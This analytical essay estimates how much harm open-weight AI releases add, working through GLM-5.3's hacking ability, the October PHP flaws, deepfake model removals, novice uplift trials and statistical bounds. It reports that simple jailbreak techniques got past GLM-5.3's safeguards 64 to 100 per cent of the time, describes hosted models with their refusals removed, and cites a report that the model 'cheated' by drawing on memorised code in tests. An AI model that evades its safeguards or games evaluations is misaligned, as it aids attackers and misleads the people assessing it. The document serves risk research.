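On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted service and held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company had trained the model to find software flaws and wanted time for more safety tests, with selected security partners working in controlled environments. Z.ai wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that ordinary customers could meanwhile subscribe to the hosted model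 from $18 a month.

These two dates could be very useful because few releases separate the effect of a more capable model so clearly from the effect of private use. A jump in attacks after 14 August would suggest that a more capable model increases attacks even when its developer can log requests and ban users. A second jump after the weights came out would suggest that private use increases them further.

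But two weeks is short, and people adopt new tools gradually. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte each it needs about 753 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. An offender who wants privacy has to rent or buy more powerful hardware, or wait for someone to make a smaller version. Saxe expects privately run AI agents to help criminals with many tasks at once, from breaking into a network to extending their access across it. Such a change would probably appear as a gradually steeper trend (β₃), which is harder to link to a specific date than a jump (β₂).

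Other models are also released around the same time. CAISI dates the release of GLM-5.2's weights to 16 June and found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was already better at building exploits.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model for selected defenders |
| 16 June | Weights of GLM-5.2 come out |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 launches, with its weights due by 27 July |
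| 14 August | GLM-5.3 launches as a hosted service |
| About 28 August | Weights of GLM-5.3 come out |
| 17 October | First reported attacks through a new flaw in PHP |
| 21 October | Fix for PHP comes out |
| 4 November | Weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro come out |

Capable open-weight models were therefore already available in the months before GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 was still a real step up in ability. By Z.ai's own figures, it scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, against 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3. The closed models Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.0 and 76.5 per cent.

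### What testers found in GLM-5.3

Three outside groups tested GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. It produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues judged that the weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to criminals, and added that defenders could benefit from the model too.

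In its 17 September assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GLM-5.3 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Each required a chain of steps, such as getting into one application and using it to reach other machines. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

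Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful attempts Irregular examined, code the model had memorised in training contributed to the answer. A model that has memorised the original program can detect what the testers changed. This doesn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original, so scores on tests like this may overstate what an attacker would gain.

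Most of these testers have something to gain from a high score. Z.ai wants customers for its model. Anthropic sells closed models and has restricted access to its own best hacking model, a policy that looks wiser if open-weight rivals are dangerous. Irregular sells security testing, and CAISI belongs to a government that treats Chinese AI as a rival. Because the testers used different tasks, their agreement makes their findings about the general level of ability more credible, but their tests don't measure how many crimes followed.

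### How large a change would show up

Suppose a national agency records an average of 400 break-ins a month, with a standard deviation of 60 from month to month. An analyst compares the average for n₀ months before a release with the average for n₁ months after it. The smallest change the analyst could reliably detect is:

Detectable change = 2.8 × σ × √(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

σ is the standard deviation. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of this size if it is real. With six months on each side, the result is 2.8 × 60 × 0.577, or 97 break-ins a month. That is 24 per cent of 400. A smaller change could easily be real and fail to reach statistical significance.

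| Comparison | Smallest change reliably detectable |
|---|---|
| Six months before, one month after | 45% |
| Six months before, three months after | 30% |
| Six months on each side | 24% |
| Six months on each side, allowing for an existing trend | 49% |
| Three years on each side | 10% |

The calculation assumes that each month varies independently of the last. An exact calculation for so few months raises the 24 per cent to about 27. Allowing for a trend raises it to 49 per cent, because a gradual rise and a single jump look similar over twelve months. Reported break-ins usually do have a trend, so 49 per cent is the more realistic figure for a single series.

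Few releases could plausibly add that much. A rise of 24 per cent takes the total from 400 to about 497, so the added break-ins would be nearly 20 per cent of the new total. If 80 per cent of the break-ins done with the model would have happened anyway (s = 0.8), offenders would have to use it in about 98 per cent of all break-ins to cause this rise. Even at s = 0.5, they would have to use it in 39 per cent.

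Detecting a 10 per cent change takes three years of data on each side of a release or removal. Waiting that long would not isolate one model's effect, because in 2026 rival open-weight models were coming out every month or two.

A better approach is to count only the incidents a model could plausibly affect. Suppose 50 of the 400 monthly break-ins use a flaw within a week of its publication, with a standard deviation of 12. By comparing the six months before a release with the six months after, an analyst could detect a change of 19 a month. If the release added 40 break-ins of this kind, the increase would be obvious in the narrower count but undetectable in the total. The analyst would have to choose the category in advance, because someone who tries twenty categories can expect one to show a "significant" change by chance.

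Z.ai's two-week delay between releasing the hosted model and releasing the weights is too short to separate their effects, unless the hosted model's effect was very large. Two weeks would contain about 184 break-ins, and only a change of more than 60 per cent could be reliably distinguished from random variation.

### Lambert's argument that little had changed

In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had been released as an open-weight model in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, that its weights had been public for more than a month, and that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". Lambert has a stake in the answer, because he has worked on open models at the Allen Institute for AI and argues for them in his newsletter, Interconnects.

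Lambert later collected the warnings he had in mind in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such abilities could be severe. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who has long warned about dangerous AI, predicted chaos, which Lambert considered more reasonable than the other two warnings. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also warned in August that open-weight models with strong hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly with Z.ai. Wiblin and Mowshowitz have no closed model to sell, but their audiences and reputations depend partly on taking such dangers seriously.

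Lambert tested the warnings fairly, by treating them as a prediction that events could prove wrong. A month without a collapse of public infrastructure is evidence against the idea that a model at this level brings immediate disaster, but much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. At 400 break-ins a month, a rise of a third could easily go unnoticed in one month of data, and many intrusions are discovered only later. Lambert himself expected an open Mythos to bring a clear increase in incidents, closer to an acceleration than to a sudden change in kind, but nobody had the data to tell that acceleration from no effect.

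Using September to judge April is also a problem because defenders had had months to prepare by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. Fasano and colleagues report that the selected users of Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. If owners had fixed many of these by late August, critical software was safer when GLM-5.3 came out than it would have been if Mythos had been released openly in April. Lambert's evidence is about GLM-5.3's effects after defenders had this head start. He doesn't estimate how much the head start reduced harm, which he would need to do to support his claim about April.

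### The October flaws

Late in October, software companies disclosed a run of critical flaws, and people began to speak of "Black October". The two most serious were in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and could let an attacker take over the computer running a site. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes sites including 4chan and the Internet Archive going offline or read-only while they waited for a fix or installed one.

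The wave came less than two months after GLM-5.3's weights were released, but that timing doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was responsible. The researchers who reported the PHP flaws had used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. A second team, which had heard only that something was coming, found the same problem in one night by asking an unnamed "frontier model" to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. The flaws were real, but OpenAI, which published the coordinated disclosure, benefits from evidence that its models help defenders.

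Attacks through the PHP flaw also began before the announcement. Amazon reported them from 17 October, four days before the planned fix. Those attackers might have found the flaw with an open-weight model, a closed one or no model, because someone had first noticed the bug in 2024, though nobody thought it important then. Later attackers might have learned of it from the fix, whose early release gave them several more hours. Work by Arora and colleagues on previously secret flaws suggests that a burst of attacks would follow the fix whatever AI had been released.

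An attack can also involve both kinds of model. Suppose a researcher uses a closed model to find a flaw, a company publishes the fix, and a criminal uses a private copy of GLM-5.3 to turn the fix into a working attack. Without the closed model, the flaw might have stayed unknown, and without the open-weight model, the criminal might have been too slow. If both models were necessary, adding the marginal harm of each would count the attack twice.

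A surge in disclosed flaws does not imply an equal surge in harm. According to Just Security, only 5 to 6 per cent of discovered flaws have historically been exploited. If that held, 1,000 extra disclosures would mean 50 or 60 extra exploited flaws, and the number of disclosures would mostly reflect how hard defenders were looking. Z.ai states that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws. The share exploited may now be higher, because models can build exploits much faster than people could.

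Open-weight models could still have contributed to the October attacks. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to lure people to the page, as Lambert points out, but the hardest technical step was done. Defenders used open-weight models too. After repairing their older versions of PHP with Claude, the Internet Archive's staff ran simulated attacks with models on their own machines.

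Lambert partly changed his mind on 30 October. He largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He wrote that he should have defined "fine", and that the word undersold what was coming for anyone who had not expected turbulence. He gave some of the people he had criticised more credit for describing a new era of instability. He mentioned a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but warned that an industry with a long history of thefts is a poor guide to new harm. In April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he had called the threat to computer infrastructure far more tangible than earlier fears about open models.

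Evidence from November and early December has not resolved the disagreement. New measurements, such as Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, cover what the models can do and don't count break-ins. By 5 December there were 14 weeks of data after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, enough to detect a change of about 30 per cent in the example above. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out ten weeks into that period, so researchers won't have six months after GLM-5.3 without another release. They do have another pair of dates, because Kimi's developer offered the model only through its own service for about two weeks before releasing the weights, according to Lambert (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*.

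The most useful new evidence would come from attackers' servers. If investigators recovered these servers and recorded which model each attacker had used, they could test whether attacks with GLM-5.3 began after 28 August and whether the same groups had previously used something else.

### Removing models from sharing sites

Removals offer natural experiments in the other direction. In the largest so far, Civitai banned models and images of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws. Civitai was the main site for sharing add-ons that let image models reproduce the likeness of real people. Will Hawkins, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had counted almost 15 million downloads of such add-ons, most of them depicting women.

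Monthly counts could not show which of three events in May caused a fall in sexual deepfakes from June onwards. Mr. Deepfakes, the best-known site for deepfake pornography, had shut down earlier in May, and on 19 May the American president signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish such images. The closure of Mr. Deepfakes also removed one of the places where researchers could have counted the images, so a fall in the count might only mean that people had moved somewhere less visible.

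The add-ons did not disappear either. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of them had reappeared on Hugging Face, and the archive that Cui and colleagues traced from 4chan preserved models after both sites had deleted them. People who had already downloaded an add-on could keep using it. The ban made add-ons harder for newcomers to find, so even a perfect study of it would measure only the effect of that added difficulty. The harm from releasing the models could be much larger.

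Runway's deletion of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024 would be an even weaker test. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was one of the most widely used open image models, and other users quickly uploaded identical copies. If the number of abusive images didn't change afterwards, that would show only that the file was still easy to get.

Smaller removals could be more informative. Before its general ban, Civitai took down models of particular people at their request. Those removals happened on many different dates, so a researcher could compare the people concerned with similar people whose models stayed up. Suppose each group has 300 people, each the subject of an average of 10 new fake images a month. If the change in one person's monthly count has a standard deviation of 8, the smallest detectable difference between the groups is 2.8 × 8 × √(1/300 + 1/300), or 1.8 images a month.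 This is 18 per cent of the average, and detecting it would not require years of data.

People may ask for a removal because the number of images of them has just jumped, and that number might have fallen again anyway. The researcher would have to compare them with people who had seen a similar jump. Some people who make the images might also switch to victims in the comparison group, which would exaggerate the effect just as switching between software flaws does. Counting all new images on the same forums, whoever they show, would reveal this switching.

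Hosting companies could provide a cleaner experiment. Some now sell access to open-weight models whose refusals they or others have removed. When such a company closes or starts enforcing rules, its records show who lost access and on what day. Investigators with legal access to those records could track what known offenders did next. The results would apply only to people willing to use a service that keeps logs.

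## Harms too rare to count

Every method so far needs events to count, and for some of the worst harms there are hardly any. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax in the United States, killing five people. Nobody can fit a trend to a handful of cases spread over decades, or learn much from comparing the months before and after a model's release when both counts are zero.

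### What a quiet period rules out

Suppose attacks of some kind happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that a quiet period leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for λ:

Upper bound on λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. If nobody used an open-weight model in a mass-casualty attack over the next sixteen months, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such attacks is 3 / 1.33, or about 2.3 a year. Hardly anyone expects attacks that often, so sixteen months without one would not settle any real disagreement.

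| Years without an attack | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 a year |
| 3 | 1 a year |
| 10 | 3 in ten years |
| 30 | 1 in ten years |
| 300 | 1 in a hundred years |

One attack every hundred years that killed 100,000 people would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year. It would take three centuries without an attack to rule out that rate.

Marginal harm is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the difference between the attack rates with and without the release. Say a release doubled the yearly chance of an attack from 1 to 2 per cent. A decade without an attack would have a 90 per cent chance at the lower rate and an 82 per cent chance at the higher one. After such a decade, someone who had started with even odds that the release doubled the rate would still put the chance at 47.5 per cent. The forum estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year from open release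 is similarly hard to refute, since it could mean a 1 per cent yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people.

The bound also assumes a constant rate. Attackers need time to prepare and models keep improving, so a few years without incidents after a release are a poor guide to later years.

### Foiled plots and heavy tails

Terrorism researchers get more data by also counting failed plots. Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said in October 2024 that MI5 and the police had stopped 43 late-stage plots since March 2017. Markus Binder and Gary Ackerman built a database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents that includes plots and attempts as well as completed attacks.

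To estimate how many plots the police missed, an analyst has to assume what share they stop. With 18 foiled plots, the estimate is two missed if the police stop 90 per cent, and between four and five if they stop 80 per cent. The analyst must also decide how many of the foiled plots would have gone ahead, which is especially doubtful when an undercover officer encouraged the plotters. Open-weight models could reduce the share of plots the police stop. Someone who gets advice from a private model has less need to ask other people, and conversations with other people are one of the main ways the police learn of a plot.

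Another approach uses the many small attacks to estimate the chance of a very large one. Deaths from terrorism roughly follow a power law, in which large attacks are rare but much less rare than a bell curve would imply. Among attacks that kill at least ten people, the share that kill at least x is:

P(deaths ≥ x) = (x / 10)^(−(α − 1))

A lower α means a heavier tail, so very large attacks are more likely. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard applied models of this kind to records of attacks from 1968 to 2007 and estimated an 11 to 35 per cent chance of at least one attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 in that period.

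The answer is very sensitive to α. In 1,000 attacks that each kill at least ten people, the chance that at least one kills 3,000 or more is 66 per cent if α is 2.2, 29 per cent if it is 2.4 and 10 per cent if it is 2.6. The method also assumes that very large attacks follow the same pattern as smaller ones, and nearly all the smaller ones involved guns and bombs. A bomb kills people near it, while a contagious disease can keep spreading. Estimating marginal harm also requires knowing how a new AI model would change the pattern, and past attacks give no information on that.

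### OpenAI's comparison before releasing gpt-oss

Developers therefore test what a model can do and compare that with what people can already get. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues built a worst-case version of the larger model by making it as capable as they could in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They compared it with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version.

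The worst-case version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The worst-case version was about level with Kimi K2 on one test, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on another, and indistinguishable from all three open-weight models on a third. It was clearly ahead of them on the fourth, a test of identifying what had gone wrong in laboratory procedures. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it averaged three to five points more than DeepSeek with web access. It never beat o3 at hacking, and no model got through any of the simulated networks without hints.

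Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, they wrote that the results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". This claim goes further than the evidence, because they had compared test scores, not harm.

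The comparison probably overstates how far gpt-oss was ahead of rival open-weight models, because the researchers did not alter those models in the same way. But it understates the importance of the release by using a version of o3 without refusals. The real o3 refuses some requests and leaves a record with OpenAI, so most attackers could not have obtained as good a substitute. OpenAI had an interest in the result, though it published enough detail for others to see these limits.

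Later releases soon overtook the baseline. By November 2026 gpt-oss-120b was just one of twelve models compared with Beam, an open-weight model from the American company Reflection AI. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), all thirteen models scored between 48 and 61 per cent on a test about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, with Beam first and four others within about a point of it. The median specialist scores below 31 per cent. By then GLM-5.3 was also far better at hacking than any model in OpenAI's comparison.

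Reflection AI nevertheless rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", because its rules base the rating on whether a model adds materially to the threat from comparable open-weight models. The rating is consistent with the scores, but a model can score highest among its peers on a pathogen test and still be rated "Limited". Wallace and colleagues had warned of this kind of risk creep and recommended assessing absolute risk as well.

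### Trials with novices

A test score measures what a model can do alone. Researchers measure uplift, which is how much a tool improves what a person can do, by giving some people a model and comparing their work with that of people who have only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a real laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models on tasks that represent the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In one of those tasks, growing cells, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance.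 Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. That is good evidence against mid-2025 models having a tenfold effect on this kind of work, but it does not rule out a doubling.

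Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat specialists on three of the four tests that had specialists' scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so people may gain more with practice.

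Both trials used models of about the same generation, so the models are unlikely to explain the difference in results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two results, suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. A trial of complete beginners could therefore miss the people who would gain more from AI.

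Amazon and the risk consultancy Nemesys Insights ran a larger trial on planning, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They had 527 people with limited scientific training write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Specialists rated the plans without knowing who had used the model. The model gave material uplift only for radiological attacks, and biology showed the least uplift. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appear both in new plans and in revisions of old ones. A smaller benefit in biology could have failed to meet this strict standard. Nobody carried out the plans, so the specialists could only guess which would have worked.

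Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filter, and the uplift no longer exceeded the thresholds when the test was repeated. Both measures would be less dependable in an open-weight model.

Reflection AI's own trial was much smaller, with ten people using Beam and ten using Kimi K3 to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Kimi users averaged 6.6 points and Beam users 0.4, but 17 of the 20 scored zero and one Kimi user scored 56. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The trial could not show this, because it had no group without AI and was too small. Even if all ten users of a model fail, the true success rate could be as high as 26 per cent, by the same reasoning as for quiet years. For a rare catastrophe, the one person who scored 56 may also matter more than the average score.

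None of these trials measures what open weights add. Three compare AI with the internet, and the fourth compares two open-weight models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so closed models were then a good substitute for open ones for at least some purposes. A trial would come much closer to measuring the marginal effect of open weights if it compared three groups: one using the internet alone, one using a closed model with its safeguards on, and one using an open-weight model.

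### Forecasts and risk models

Experts can estimate quantities that trials cannot measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong forecasting records, to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. If gene-synthesis orders also had to be screened and AI models had safeguards, the estimate was 0.4 per cent.

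The rise of 1.2 percentage points implies at least 1,200 extra deaths a year on average. But the chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97 per cent at the lower rate and 86 per cent at the higher one, so experience will not soon show which rate is correct.

Some related forecasts are easier to check, and they were wrong in both directions. Most of the specialists expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 already had by April 2025. For the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of people with AI and 12 per cent of those without it would finish the core tasks. They overestimated both the success rates and the benefit of AI. Forecasters who underestimate what models can do and overestimate how much this helps a novice can get the overall risk about right only if the two errors cancel out.

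Insurers face a similar problem with terrorism. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing detailed written scenarios of AI catastrophes with insurers' estimates of their probability and cost. The US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that it should also require them to price the most severe AI risks. People could then compare and criticise explicit estimates. But an insurer that misprices a hypothetical attack loses no money, so the exercise lacks a real market's financial incentive for accuracy.

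A quantitative risk model breaks the estimate into parts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to hacking. It comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit whose general methodology starts from a world without language models. SaferAI built nine models of different attacks, each divided into steps. In a Delphi study, experts estimated how AI with a given test score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. The experts saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. SaferAI also used language models to simulate more experts, and combined the estimates using many random draws.

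In the models, AI makes attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, and the mix of these effects varies by attack. Small changes can combine to produce many more successful attacks. If 100 attackers make two attempts a year each and 5 per cent of attempts succeed, there are ten successful attacks a year. With 120 attackers, three attempts each and a 6 per cent success rate, there are nearly 22.

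This structure lets two analysts see whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the chance of success, but it doesn't improve the inputs. Simulated experts are a particular concern because a language model's estimate may mostly repeat published opinion. To estimate what open weights add, the experts would also have to answer every question twice, once for a world with open-weight models and once for a world with only closed ones.

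### From a difference in ability to a difference in harm

A fourfold gain on a test can correspond to almost any change in harm. For example, an attack might require three planning steps and one laboratory step, all independent. If a novice has a 20 per cent chance of completing each planning step and a 1 per cent chance of completing the laboratory step, the whole attack succeeds once in 12,500 attempts. If a model raises the chance for each planning step to 80 per cent, the attack succeeds about once in 195 attempts, which is 64 times as often. Help with planning alone cannot raise the chance of success above 1 per cent.

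The harm the model adds depends partly on how many people attempt an attack, which can't be learned by testing the model. With 100 attempts a year, the model would raise the expected number of attacks from one in 125 years to about one every two years. With one attempt a year, the expected number would be one in 195 years even with the model. If a closed model could already raise the chance of success at each planning step to 75 per cent, the open-weight model would add only about 0.09 attacks a year at 100 attempts.

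History gives some reason to expect that people will do much less harm than their abilities suggest. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and a lot of money but still did not build a true weapon of mass destruction. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* describes AI's likely effect on terrorism as "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. Broekaret and Clarke, who study how the Islamic State adopts technology, also favor a sober view of the threat, but they say counterterrorism agencies should not overlook rare extreme events or open-source models.

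Some terrorists almost certainly want to use AI. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, described the use of AI in interviews for *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026). Juelich also reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for attacks, including bombings, from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four are closed services, so an open-weight model may offer little beyond privacy to someone planning a conventional attack, though they might value that privacy highly.

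Evidence of a model's abilities is useful because it is available before release, when the developer can still decide to withhold the model. Waiting for attacks would mean accepting the harm first, and one or two attacks would still be too few to estimate the rate. If the worst-case version of a model does no better than existing tools at any important step, its release probably adds little to what those tools already allow. If it does much better, the developer has a reason to withhold it even without knowing how many people would misuse it.

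Low scores are the weak point of these tests, because the testers may have failed to draw out the model's full abilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. His warning is fair when the question is whether a model is safe in absolute terms, but it matters less when comparing models, provided that the testers worked equally hard on each.

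Predictions offer another check on such judgements. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack using AI may occur. If an attack happens, investigators can compare the predictions with what the attackers did. One attack would be a small test, and investigators would learn more from it about how AI-enabled attacks happen than about how often. Until then, researchers could make similar predictions about more common events, for example by forecasting how many foiled plotters the police will find with an open-weight model on their computers.

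## Combining the pieces into a range

An analyst can estimate marginal harm more honestly by giving each input a range and working out what the ranges together imply. Multiplying a best guess for each input produces a single figure that looks far more exact than the evidence behind it.

### A worked example

This example uses invented inputs for one kind of misuse in one country over a year. The average harm of an act (h) is 1.

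| Input | Value that gives the least harm | Value that gives the most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of acts (N) | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Tool share (w) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Substitution rate (s) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Relative harm of a substitute act (r) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Marginal harm, N × w × h × (1 − s × r) | 800 | 96,000 |

The highest result is 120 times the lowest. N accounts for a factor of 10 and w for a factor of 2. The substitution term, 1 − s × r, runs from 0.1 to 0.6 and accounts for the remaining factor of 6. Most of that factor of 6 comes from s, which would produce a factor of 5 even if r were known to be 1.

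A sensitivity analysis varies the inputs one at a time to find out which affect the result most. Here it shows how much the range would shrink if researchers knew one input precisely and the others stayed as uncertain as they are now.

| New measurement | Highest result divided by lowest |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| w to within 5 points (0.55 to 0.65) | 71 |
| s to within 5 points (0.65 to 0.75) | 38 |
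| N to within a factor of two (60,000 to 120,000) | 24 |
| All three | 4.5 |

A better count of N would narrow the range most, and a sample of seized devices to measure w would narrow it least. Even with all three measurements, the range would run from 8,250 to 37,440 units.

Which term adds the most uncertainty depends on the crime. Household surveys already give a reasonable N for fraud against individuals, but a plausible s of 0.85 to 0.98 makes the substitution term uncertain by a factor of 7.5 if r is 1. Money for fraud research should therefore go towards finding out what offenders would have done otherwise. For AI-made child abuse imagery, N is more uncertain than the substitution term, because nobody knows whether hotline analysts see one image in 100 or one in 10,000, while an s of 0.05 to 0.4 contributes a factor of only 1.6.

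### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to report what can be concluded from incomplete data without guessing the missing values. The analyst fills the gap with the most extreme values possible, which gives a lower and an upper bound, and then adds assumptions one at a time to show readers how much each one narrows the range.

Suppose researchers ask 200 convicted offenders what they would have done without an open-weight model. Of the 120 who answer, 90 would have used another tool. The other 80 refuse to answer. Let a be the share who answered, s₁ the substitution rate among them and s₀ the unknown rate among those who refused:

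s = a × s₁ + (1 − a) × s₀

Here a is 0.6 and s₁ is 0.75, so s is 0.45 if none of the refusers had a substitute and 0.85 if all of them did. The width of this range, 0.4, is the share who refused. Interviewing 2,000 offenders would not narrow the range if 40 per cent still refused.

With N at 100,000, w at 0.6 and r at 1, these bounds put marginal harm between 9,000 and 33,000 units. Assuming that the refusers resemble the others gives a single estimate of 15,000. The weaker assumption that refusers were no more likely than the others to have a substitute gives 15,000 to 33,000. It might hold if refusers had more to hide and needed a private model. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

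The interview bounds are worst-case only about the refusals. They still depend on the 120 answers being true and the convicted offenders being typical. Similarly, 96,000 is a ceiling in the first example only if N cannot exceed 200,000. If 200,000 is an expert's high guess, the true figure could be above 96,000.

### Simulation and correlated inputs

The marginal harm reaches 800 or 96,000 only if every input takes its most extreme value at once, which is unlikely if the inputs are unrelated. In a simulation, a computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the marginal harm, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times.

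Suppose all values of w, s and r within their ranges are equally likely, and N is as likely to be between 20,000 and 40,000 as between 100,000 and 200,000. The median result is then about 13,000 units, and 90 per cent of results fall between about 3,700 and 45,000. The top of this range is 12 times the bottom, rather than 120 times.

Much of that improvement comes from assumptions about which values are likely. If every whole number from 20,000 to 200,000 is an equally likely value of N, the median rises to about 21,500, even though the evidence about the crime hasn't changed. An analyst who can't defend the choice of distribution should publish the results for several.

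The simulation also assumed that the inputs are independent, which is doubtful. Strict safeguards on closed models lower s and also raise w by pushing offenders towards open-weight models, and both changes increase marginal harm. In the extreme case where all four inputs move together towards more or less harm, the 90 per cent range widens to about 1,200 to 80,000 units.

Correlation can also narrow a range. For example, w may be high only when many casual offenders use a free model they could easily do without, in which case s would be high too. With r at 1, the share of all acts that the releases added, w × (1 − s), would then vary by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 10.

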